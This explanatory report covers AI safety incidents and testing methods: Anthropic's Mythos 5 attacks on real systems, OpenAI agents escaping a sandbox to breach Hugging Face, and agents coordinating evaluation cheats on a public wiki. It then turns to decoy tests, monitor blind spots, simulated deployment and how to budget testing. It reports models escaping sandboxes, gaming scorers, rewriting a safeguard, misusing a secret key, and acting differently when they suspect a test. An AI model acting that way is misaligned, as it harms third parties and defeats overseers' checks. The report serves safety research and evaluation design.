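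A short test can make a model look more obedient than it is over a long session. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and added a reminder to stay within the exercise. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns had followed the reminder.

Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. It had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards, but had not anticipated how severe they could become in this setting.

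Anthropic had also seen a small warning before it released Mythos 5. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure. The other version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had previously seen between training runs. Staff found this second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

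Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave out the practice tasks. It later used 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning to compare the released model with a version trained on more of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the released model averaged about 4.1 and the other version about 2.8. The original alignment tests were too imprecise to confirm a difference, and more sessions on impossible tasks might have settled the question before release.

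Monitoring did not make up for the gaps in testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company's monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time, but usually ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

Anthropic might have missed the most serious incident even if it had reviewed every transcript. When it ran its monitor on the old transcripts, the monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor concluded from this that nobody was being harmed. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions. Anthropic has since built monitors that block escape attempts as they happen. These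 reliably catch the behaviour in the old transcripts, but Anthropic built them after it knew what to look for.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic's complaint that the company also blamed the misconfiguration in a letter to Congress and later retreated from this claim. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

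By September, Anthropic had concluded that the incidents involved misalignment and that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. In one experiment, it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result in isolation from the rest of the incident. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

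In another experiment, Anthropic edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Stronger signs that the target was real made the model much more likely to say that it might be (88%, compared with about 11%). But the model still went ahead about 45% of the time, whichever signs it saw. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from following its original plan. This is strong evidence against the July explanation, because a model that was simply mistaken should have become more cautious as the evidence grew. However, the edited transcripts still contained the model's earlier actions, which may have made it more likely to continue.

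Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed. This is compatible with its later view, because sealing them would have prevented the harm without making the models more careful.

In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after the incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. It kept the rating at "low" when it released Mythos 5.1 in September.

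### Turning the incidents into tests

Anthropic used its audit software to build three scenarios from the summer's incidents, including one based on OpenAI's case, and made them a standard part of testing before release. The hacking scenario recreates an exercise that can only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. The sandbox scenario gives models software tasks they can't complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox.

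| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking scenario | Attempted escape in the sandbox scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In June, Anthropic's assessment found Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 about equally aligned overall, but in the hacking scenario, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions twice as often as Opus 4.8. At a rate of 82%, the failure was common enough that a few sessions of the right scenario would almost certainly have revealed it in the audit.

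The results are less useful for judging how safe the newer models are. Whenever a model did something severely harmful in the hacking scenario, it had first correctly described at least part of the setting as fake. The investigator was also trying to provoke bad behaviour. Some of the 33% for Mythos 5.1 may therefore reflect an unconvincing simulation rather than a willingness to harm real people. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 did worse than every other production model in all the replications, but its chart for the sandbox scenario shows Sonnet 4.6 doing worse.

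Anthropic also added three measures to the main audit, just as it had turned the login-screen problem in its training environments into a test. They cover motivated reasoning, attempts to escape a sandbox, and dangerous actions by a model that has concluded its setting is not real. On all three, Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5.

### One escape in thousands of trials

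While testing Fable 5.1 before release, one of Anthropic's partners found a milder case. In one of thousands of trials, the model used a flaw in the partner's sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same test. The partner fixed the flaw before testing Opus 5, so nobody knows whether that model would have used it too.

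The partner called this a borderline case rather than a severe breach, and Anthropic rated its severity as low. The models did not hide what they had done or change anything outside the test, and they used the extra information only to complete their task. Anthropic says outside partners reported two other observations, which it considers less concerning and needs permission to describe.

Unlike the July incidents, this behaviour was rare. The same model, tested as Mythos 5.1, made no escape attempts in Anthropic's new sandbox scenario. Exposing the behaviour took many runs in an environment that happened to have a real flaw.

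### METR's reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its conclusion about misalignment on eight claims. One is that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company's alignment assessment, which includes the audit, provides part of the support for this claim.

On October 20, METR published a review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld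 from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The audit's record partly supports these doubts, since the June assessment did not distinguish Mythos 5 from a model that behaved much better in the later hacking scenario. METR's reason for accepting the "low" rating may not last either. If the risk is low mainly because models lack certain abilities, it could rise as they gain those abilities, even if their alignment stays the same.

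The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback and kept all their conclusions.

METR has since gained more access. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis. In September, Anthropic had also agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents it had found, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

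METR had extensive non-public data for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which covered automated AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

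## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and the test built from it

Anthropic searched its old records because of OpenAI's disclosure about its own hacking tests. In July 2026, OpenAI models left a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. GPT-6 Astra never failed a test modelled on the incident, according to the system card OpenAI published on September 3.

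### How the models got out

The models were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages through an internal server. They turned that server into a message board, then found flaws in it that let them reach the internet. Some looked for the benchmark's solutions on Hugging Face and broke in using login details they had found exposed online and previously unknown flaws.

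According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed its involvement on July 21. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

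Impossible tasks seem to have been a major cause. No OpenAI model had solved any of 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The models rarely gave up, and OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products allow.

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents were involved. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task, and they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many agents believed the scorer would check whether they had used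 the intended flaw. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, but the people on call advised that the run could continue. The package server failed on July 4, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the route they had used, rebuilt the server and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. By the next day, agents were back on the internet. OpenAI had fixed a flaw in the server but had not changed the models' tendency to look for others.

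OpenAI had also seen a smaller failure of this kind. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods that misbehaved during internal use in ways the pre-release tests had not covered. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could also submit them to a public website. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before letting staff use the model again. But OpenAI did not run its monitors of models' reasoning on the July hacking tests, and Anthropic's monitoring had a similar gap.

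### The decoy test

For the new test, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag outside the assigned target, in the software around the test. One of the two decoys is a package server with a flaw that lets an ordinary user become an administrator, much like the flaw that agents exploited in June. Breaking into a decoy takes about as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems, so a model is unlikely to do it by accident. The model should leave the decoy alone however often it fails at the assigned problem.

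At maximum reasoning effort and without product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs, while Astra mounted none. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs, so it almost always had a reason to cheat.

The text of the card doesn't give the number of runs, but another of its figures implies a rough minimum. OpenAI reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on this test. For the rate to round to 0.2%, there must have been at least 400 cases, even if Astra made only one such attempt. If Astra had 400 independent runs at maximum effort, the rule of three would put its attack rate below about 0.75%. The true limit could be higher, because some of the 400 cases may come from lower effort settings, and repeated runs of a few problems are not fully independent.

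The 55.4% figure is for GPT-5.6 Sol without the software and system prompt of the finished product that customers use. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding these could reduce a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100. The July incident happened without those protections, so the 55.4% is the relevant figure for OpenAI's internal testing.

OpenAI began repeating the decoy test almost immediately. On September 22, it reported results from a slightly updated version. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoy in 59.6% of runs and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna in 19.7%, while Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna never did. A week later, OpenAI added results for "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, with simulated time limits of up to a year. The software flagged one run, but manual review showed it was a false alarm. The test can no longer distinguish between OpenAI's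 newest models, but it would still reveal a future model that attacks the decoy.

### What a score of zero shows

OpenAI revised the card on September 9, adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and clarifying how the tests relate to Astra's training. It built two related tests, about blocked commands and warnings, after that training had finished. OpenAI developed the decoy test after the incident and did not build training environments to imitate it, but it doesn't say whether Astra's training was over by then. Training had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

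The zero has at least three possible explanations. OpenAI may have fixed only this case, so that Astra leaves package servers alone during hacking problems but would take a different shortcut elsewhere. OpenAI may have fixed the broader failure, so that Astra stays within its permissions whenever it gets stuck. Or Astra may have recognised the test and behaved well for that reason.

Results from different situations help to separate the first two explanations:

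| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking the decoy | 55.4% | 0% |
| Trying to get around a reviewer that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Following improper instructions from a message board | 52% | 0% |

Astra improved on all four tests, including the two built after its training, so OpenAI probably did more than fix one case. But Astra still worked around restrictions in almost a fifth of runs, mostly in low-stakes situations. It also posted to or otherwise engaged with the message board in 27% of runs, but did not follow the improper instructions there.

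Astra never touched the decoy, but a test by the UK's AI Security Institute gives the clearest reason not to generalise from that result. The test, which also resembled the July incident, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). For example, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to win the developers' trust. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

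Astra often considered that the institute's exercise might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. It might behave better towards real targets. But Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real company while reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation offers little reassurance.

Astra could also have done well in some runs because it recognized the test. OpenAI had another model search Astra's written reasoning for thoughts about how it would be graded or monitored. These were much more common in the decoy test than in replays of ordinary coding work, and were mostly about whether the task was impossible on purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about the decoy itself, yet attacked it in more than half its runs, so suspecting a trap does not always stop a model from attacking.

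Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and found that the model mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it. OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol can, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

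A lab could test the narrowest explanation by moving the decoy into tasks unrelated to hacking or package servers. It is harder to rule out that the model recognized the decoy, because a planted decoy is artificial in any task. A lab could instead start from tasks that people actually gave a model.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. The method has five steps:

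1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated audit to search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each item, and count how often each one occurs.
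5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The lab can therefore use the same set of replies to find new failures, through the audit in step 3, and to recheck known ones, with the fixed graders in step 4. When the audit finds a failure in one release, the lab adds it to the count for the next and doesn't have to write new prompts to test for it.

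Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They know of only one new kind of misalignment that appeared in ChatGPT during that time, which they call calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Their retrospective test showed that the audit would have found the problem before release. That is encouraging, but one fairly common failure is little evidence of how well the audit would find others.

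The counts were useful mainly when behaviour changed. For types of prohibited content whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts that OpenAI uses in its system cards. For GPT-5.4, however, the replays did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

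The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, where the replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. A lab relying on that forecast would have wrongly thought it had nearly eliminated a known failure. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the replay software and the real product, which they think they can reduce.

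Replays are much harder to recognise as tests than traditional tests are. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of replayed ones and between 99% and 100% of traditional tests as tests. But replays are poor at finding rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit in these experiments at failures that occur about once in 200,000 messages, and recommends red teaming and targeted tests for anything rarer.

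OpenAI also runs purely exploratory searches of real conversations. Reasoning models look for points where a user's mood worsens and assess whether ChatGPT may have caused it. They then group the cases to find common themes. This could reveal a problem that no grader tests for, if it upsets people. It would be less useful for finding the kind of flattery that GPT-4o's users enjoyed.

### The Astra simulation

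For the Astra card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each redid the last turn of every task. Another language model imitated the responses of outside tools so neither model could damage live systems.

A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%) for serious misbehaviour, meaning something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In one flagged turn, Astra had been asked to investigate duplicate notifications. It took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another task, it rewrote a safeguard that had stopped it from releasing unreviewed code. Astra searched for login details more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even though its serious misbehaviour was rarer overall.

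The measurement also seems stable enough for rechecking. When OpenAI later evaluated GPT-6 Sol on 50,319 tasks, it reran GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate of serious flags was 0.131%, almost the same as before. GPT-6 Sol's rate was 0.083%.

These replays were less convincing than the chat ones. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. After OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated suspicion does not explain the difference. However, the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and if Astra reveals less there, the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour.

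Replaying employees' coding tasks would probably not have predicted the July incident. The incident arose during training and evaluation, where agents spent extremely long on impossible problems and shared a live server. A replay covers only one turn and imitates the tools, so agents have no shared server where they could leave each other messages. To look for such failures, OpenAI would need to examine its own training runs and evaluations, as it did after the incident.

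### The incident that outsiders found

On September 4, the day after OpenAI released Astra, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported another case. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents had used the wiki to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations.

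The activity went back to mid-May, around the time agents began leaving messages on OpenAI's package server. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it was similar to ones it had already shared, and promised to set standards for when to report such incidents.

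The wiki may well show the same kind of failure as the package server, but it also showed that agents would set up a message board on a public website as well as on a company's internal server, and that this could go on at a large scale. A second example in a different place helps testers tell which features of an incident matter, so they can test for the kind of failure instead of the single case. Outsiders who know of only one example can't easily judge whether a developer's new test is that general.

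## How to divide a fixed testing budget

Each time a lab turns an incident into a test, as OpenAI did with its decoy, it has more to recheck before the next release. Unless the budget grows, the extra rechecking leaves less time to search for new failures. A lab can decide how to divide its time by comparing what one more hour of each would achieve.

### Comparing the last hour of each

A lab should divide its testing time so that the last hour spent searching for new failures prevents as much expected harm as the last hour spent rechecking known ones. Economists apply this rule to any fixed budget. If another hour of searching would prevent more harm than the last hour of rechecking did, the lab gains by moving an hour from rechecking to searching. Even if rechecking prevents more harm in total, it may not deserve more time, because the lab has already run its most useful checks.

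For a known failure, the benefit of an hour of rechecking is:

(chance that the failure has returned × chance that the test detects it × harm prevented) ÷ hours the test takes

For exploration, it is:

(expected number of new failures found per session × average harm prevented) ÷ hours per session

The second formula has no separate term for the chance of detection because it counts only failures that testers notice. In both formulas, the harm prevented depends on the failure's severity and on what would have happened without the test. Finding a failure prevents little harm if users would have reported it within an hour, or if the lab releases the model anyway. Finding a new failure also has some value beyond the current release, because the lab can add a test for it to the standing suite.

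Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* applies similar reasoning to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. A company can compare the costs of set-up, each round of fuzzing and handling each bug with the expected cost of responding to security flaws that fuzzing would have caught. It should stop when another round would cost more than it saves.

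An AI lab can measure its testing hours but has to estimate most of the other inputs. Testers can estimate the chance of finding a new failure from their own records, although it seems like the hardest input to estimate because nobody has seen these failures yet.

### Estimating the chance of a new failure

The method comes from ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest can't count the species the sample missed, but if many species appear in it only once, there are probably many more to find. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this idea to software testing, treating each test input as an insect and each distinct behaviour of the program, such as a path through its code, as a species.

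By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that a lab's next test session reveals a new failure mode is about *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is the number of failure modes seen exactly once and *n* is the number of sessions so far.

Suppose a team has run 1,000 exploratory sessions and 12 failure modes have appeared exactly once, each in a different session. Then 12 of the 1,000 sessions revealed a failure mode that none of the other 999 did. The next session is in much the same position as any of the 1,000, so it has about a 1.2% chance of revealing a new failure mode.

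Böhme checked such estimates on six open-source programs, using the equivalent of 8.2 months of fuzzing with the tool AFL. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more tests. This is encouraging for exploratory testing because AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and varies them, much as a tester follows up an odd result, rather than sampling at random. But AFL runs far more tests than a team of people can, so estimates from a few hundred sessions will be rougher.

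Even when testing has found no errors, the Good–Turing estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one, because a first error would be a new species (*Assurances in Software Testing*, 2018). For a single kind of failure chosen in advance, the rule of three can give a tighter limit, which is 0.3% after 1,000 clean sessions. The Good–Turing estimate covers every kind of failure that testers would recognise, including kinds that nobody has named.

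### Why new failures become expensive

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used more than four years of computing time on almost 300 open-source programs to compare the computing power needed to find new flaws with that needed to find known ones again. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same flaws in half the time. On one set of programs, 512 machines would need less than a minute to expose the flaws that one machine exposed in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But finding more flaws in a fixed time takes exponentially more machines, perhaps twice as many for each additional flaw.

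Böhme and Falk estimated how hundreds of machines would perform on each program by recording ordinary runs and rescaling the times. They assumed that the machines could share their work without delay, so real machines would take longer.

The pattern arises when failure modes vary widely in frequency. Suppose as many failure modes occur once every 1,000 to 2,000 tests as once every 2,000 to 4,000, and so on. Each doubling of the number of tests then reveals about the same number of new failure modes.

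If exploratory testing of an AI model followed this pattern, the team with 12 failures seen once would find about 8 more (12 × ln 2) in its next 1,000 sessions, and would need another 2,000 sessions to find the next 8. The chance that a session finds a new failure would fall from 1.2% to 0.6% after 2,000 total sessions and 0.3% after 4,000.

Long forecasts of this kind are unreliable. A common formula in ecology also uses the number of species seen exactly twice. If six failure modes had appeared twice, it would predict 7.6 new ones in the next 1,000 sessions, close to the 8.3 from the doubling pattern. Over the next 9,000 sessions, it would predict 12, while the doubling pattern predicts 28. A lab would do better to plan a few hundred sessions at a time and update its estimate after each batch.

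These results don't show that rechecking is the better use of an hour. Böhme and Falk's fuzzers rediscovered flaws that were still in the programs, but a regression check usually tests for a failure that the lab has fixed, and most of the time that failure has not come back.

### A worked example

Suppose the same team has 100 hours left. An exploratory session takes one hour, so 100 more sessions should reveal about 1.2 new failures (100 × 0.012), or slightly fewer because the chance of finding a new one falls as the team finds more. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on a count of only 12. The long-run average for that count could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 21, which would mean 0.6 to 2.1 new failures.

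The team also has tests for 200 known failures, each with a 0.5% chance of having returned. Rechecking one takes half an hour, so rechecking all 200 takes 100 hours. If the tests always detect a failure that has returned, they should find about one (200 × 0.005).

If known and new failures are equally severe, the two options are too close to rank. The table shows how the answer changes under other assumptions. In it, an average new failure has a harm of 1, and so does a known failure unless the row gives a different figure.

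| Assumption | Harm prevented by exploring | Harm prevented by rechecking | Better use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.2 | 1.0 | No clear difference |
| Known failures are five times as severe | 1.2 | 5.0 | Rechecking |
| New failures are five times as severe | 6.0 | 1.0 | Exploring |
| Tests miss half of the returned failures | 1.2 | 0.5 | Exploring |
| Automation cuts rechecking to 10 hours | 0.12 in 10 hours | 1.0 in 10 hours | Rechecking, then exploring for 90 hours |
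| Small update: 0.05% chance of return | 1.2 | 0.1 | Exploring |
| New model: 5% chance of return, three times as many discoveries | 3.6 | 10.0 | Rechecking |

A large change to the model makes old failures more likely to return and may also introduce new ones. The record of 1,000 sessions describes the model before the change. The team can recheck known failures first, then use its early exploratory sessions to start a new count.

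Rechecking also finds fewer failures with each pass. If each complete pass catches an average of 80% of the returned failures not yet found, a second pass on the same model finds only another 16% of the total. A lab with quick automated checks should therefore run them all once and spend most of the remaining time looking for new failures.

It is often best to combine rechecking and exploring, even when the two look equally productive. Suppose the latest training mainly affected behaviour covered by 20 of the 200 tests. The known failures covered by those 20 tests each have a 4% chance of having returned, and the other 180 each have a 0.11% chance. The expected total is still one, but the first 20 tests should find 0.8 failures in 10 hours, and the other 180 should find 0.2 in 90 hours. If the team runs the 20 tests and then explores for 90 hours, it should find up to about 1.9 failures,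 compared with 1.0 from rechecking alone and 1.2 from exploring alone.

Under the doubling pattern, exploring would remain a better use of time than the other 180 tests until the team had done about 5,400 sessions in total. If automation cut the time those tests take to a tenth, they would be the better choice straight away.

This calculation depends on correctly guessing which failures the update made more likely. Training can have unintended effects, so the lab should not set the chance for the remaining tests at zero.

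A lab that lets an AI agent plan the tests should also check how the agent uses the budget. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) reports an experiment in which language-model agents had 60 noisy measurements with which to choose among candidates. Even with prompts revised to clarify the goal and the budget, the agents used at least 74.8% of their measurements on candidates they had already tested. A simple rule for the same task used about 24% that way. This result is a reason to limit an agent's retesting in advance, although repeating a noisy measurement is different from looking for a regression.

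### How many trials a recheck needs

The example treats a known failure as either present or absent. With AI models, evaluators usually need to find out whether a failure has become more common, which can take far more trials.

Suppose a failure occurred in 1% of trials with the old model, and the lab wants to detect a rise to 3%. A standard formula gives the number of trials needed per model:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

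Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is 764, and a slightly more exact version gives about 770.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Trials per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | about 100 |
| 1% | 3% | about 770 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | about 7,800 |

Checking 200 failures at 770 trials each would take 154,000 trials of the new model. That may be practical for single messages that a program can send and grade, but not for agent tasks that each take an hour. The lab can reuse its results for the old model only if the test conditions have not changed.

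Twenty trials would almost certainly reveal a failure that now occurs half the time. If it occurs 3% of the time, they would have only a 46% chance of showing it even once, and one case wouldn't show that the rate had risen. Small rechecks are therefore good at catching a failure that has fully returned, but not a slight increase.

Testing many failures also produces false alarms. If none of the 200 had become more common, about five would still show a statistically significant rise by chance. In the worked example, only about one failure has really returned. Repeating the test for each flagged failure would remove nearly all the false alarms, but it would also lower the chance of detecting a real rise from 80% to 64% (0.8²), since both tests would have to detect it.

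### Shortening the standing suite

If rechecking takes too long, a lab can run only part of the suite. In *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), Ling, Lin and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks. On several widely used benchmarks, fewer than 20% of the items can give results close to those of the full set. *Scales++* (2025) cites earlier work that estimated full scores to within 2% on average from a small set of items, which were chosen using the results of 319 models.

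Ling and colleagues found no proportion of items that is safe for every benchmark. The number of items needed depends partly on how small a difference the lab wants to detect. Many methods choose items using older models' results. These methods may do little better than choosing at random when a new model is much more capable.

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) tested several methods of estimating a benchmark's full score from fewer questions, using a data-analysis agent at Meta. A full run of the agent's 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. The paper used 287 runs to set up each method and 287 later runs to test it. The most accurate method chose each question based on the agent's earlier answers. With 200 questions, its estimate of the full score was off by 1.03 percentage points on average, compared with 1.79 for a random selection. Meta nevertheless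 adopted a fixed set of questions covering the range of difficulty, because it was simpler to run.

She and Lin also tried reusing old results for questions that the agent had almost always passed or almost always failed in the previous week. This was less accurate than random selection. The average error was 1.54 points when the agent answered 69% of the questions and old results filled in the rest, compared with 0.93 points for a random 67% of the questions.

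A more basic flaw in reusing old results for regression checks is that it assumes the model will still pass whatever it has always passed, which is what these checks are meant to test.

In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that fix software. They grouped tasks by whether earlier versions had passed them, then used records of the agents' steps to pick the most typical tasks in each group. Running 10% of the tasks cut the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) from 3.44 billion to 345 million, with a median error below 5%. Simpler methods were riskier, and even the best could be off by as much as 35% with an unlucky selection.

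Typical tasks are a sensible choice for estimating an overall pass rate, but a safety failure may occur only in unusual ones. *EffiEval* (2025) gives a related warning that its method of picking items to cover a range of abilities can produce a set with a different balance from the original.

Most of this research measures how well a short suite predicts a model's overall score or rank, but a safety team also needs to know whether a particular failure has returned. She and Lin did not measure how well their short versions detect such regressions. If a lab runs a random 40 of its 200 tests, it saves 80% of the time but also has an 80% chance of skipping the test for any one returned failure. The benefit per hour of testing stays the same, so the lab's only gain is time it can spend elsewhere.

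Shortening a test suite works better when related failures tend to return together. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) point out in *CASPER* that a single failed case is weak evidence about a language model, because a better version may still fail some cases that the old one passed. But an overall score doesn't show which behaviour has changed, so they divide a suite into groups of similar tests on which the old version performed consistently.

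After a change to the model or its prompt, the system runs a few tests from each group. It checks whether the agent succeeded and how it worked, for example whether it kept switching between reading and editing code. It then ranks the groups by how likely the agent is to have got worse at them, and the team tests the most likely ones more fully. In experiments on fixing software, this found the affected groups sooner than testing in random order did, including when the budget was small.

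A safety team could give ten related failures 77 trials each instead of giving one failure 770. Combining the results would let the team detect a rise from 1% to 3% across the group with a tenth of the trials needed to test each failure fully. The team would probably miss a rise in just one of the ten.

The choice of method also depends on the tester's access to the model. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) notes that many selection techniques use information from inside the model, which outside testers often can't get for commercial agents. It proposes a method that doesn't need it. A lab testing its own model has more options than an outside evaluator with the same number of hours.

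### Where the estimates can fail

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that future sessions will resemble past ones, so it does not predict what a more skilled tester would find. For example, an estimate based on Gray Swan's older automated attacker would have been far too low for the stronger version. A team should start a new count whenever it changes its testers, tools or type of scenario, and keep separate counts for very different kinds of session.

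If the team rarely finds new failures any more, trying a new language, a longer task or a different attacker may reveal more of them than another hundred sessions of the same kind.

The estimate also depends on how testers count failures. OpenAI's agents left messages for each other on an internal package server and on a public wiki, which a team could record as one failure mode or two. If the team in the worked example decided that six of its 12 rare failures were variants of common ones, its estimate of the chance of discovery would halve. The team should agree before testing on what counts as a separate failure. It could also have two people sort the same records independently to see how much the estimate depends on judgement.

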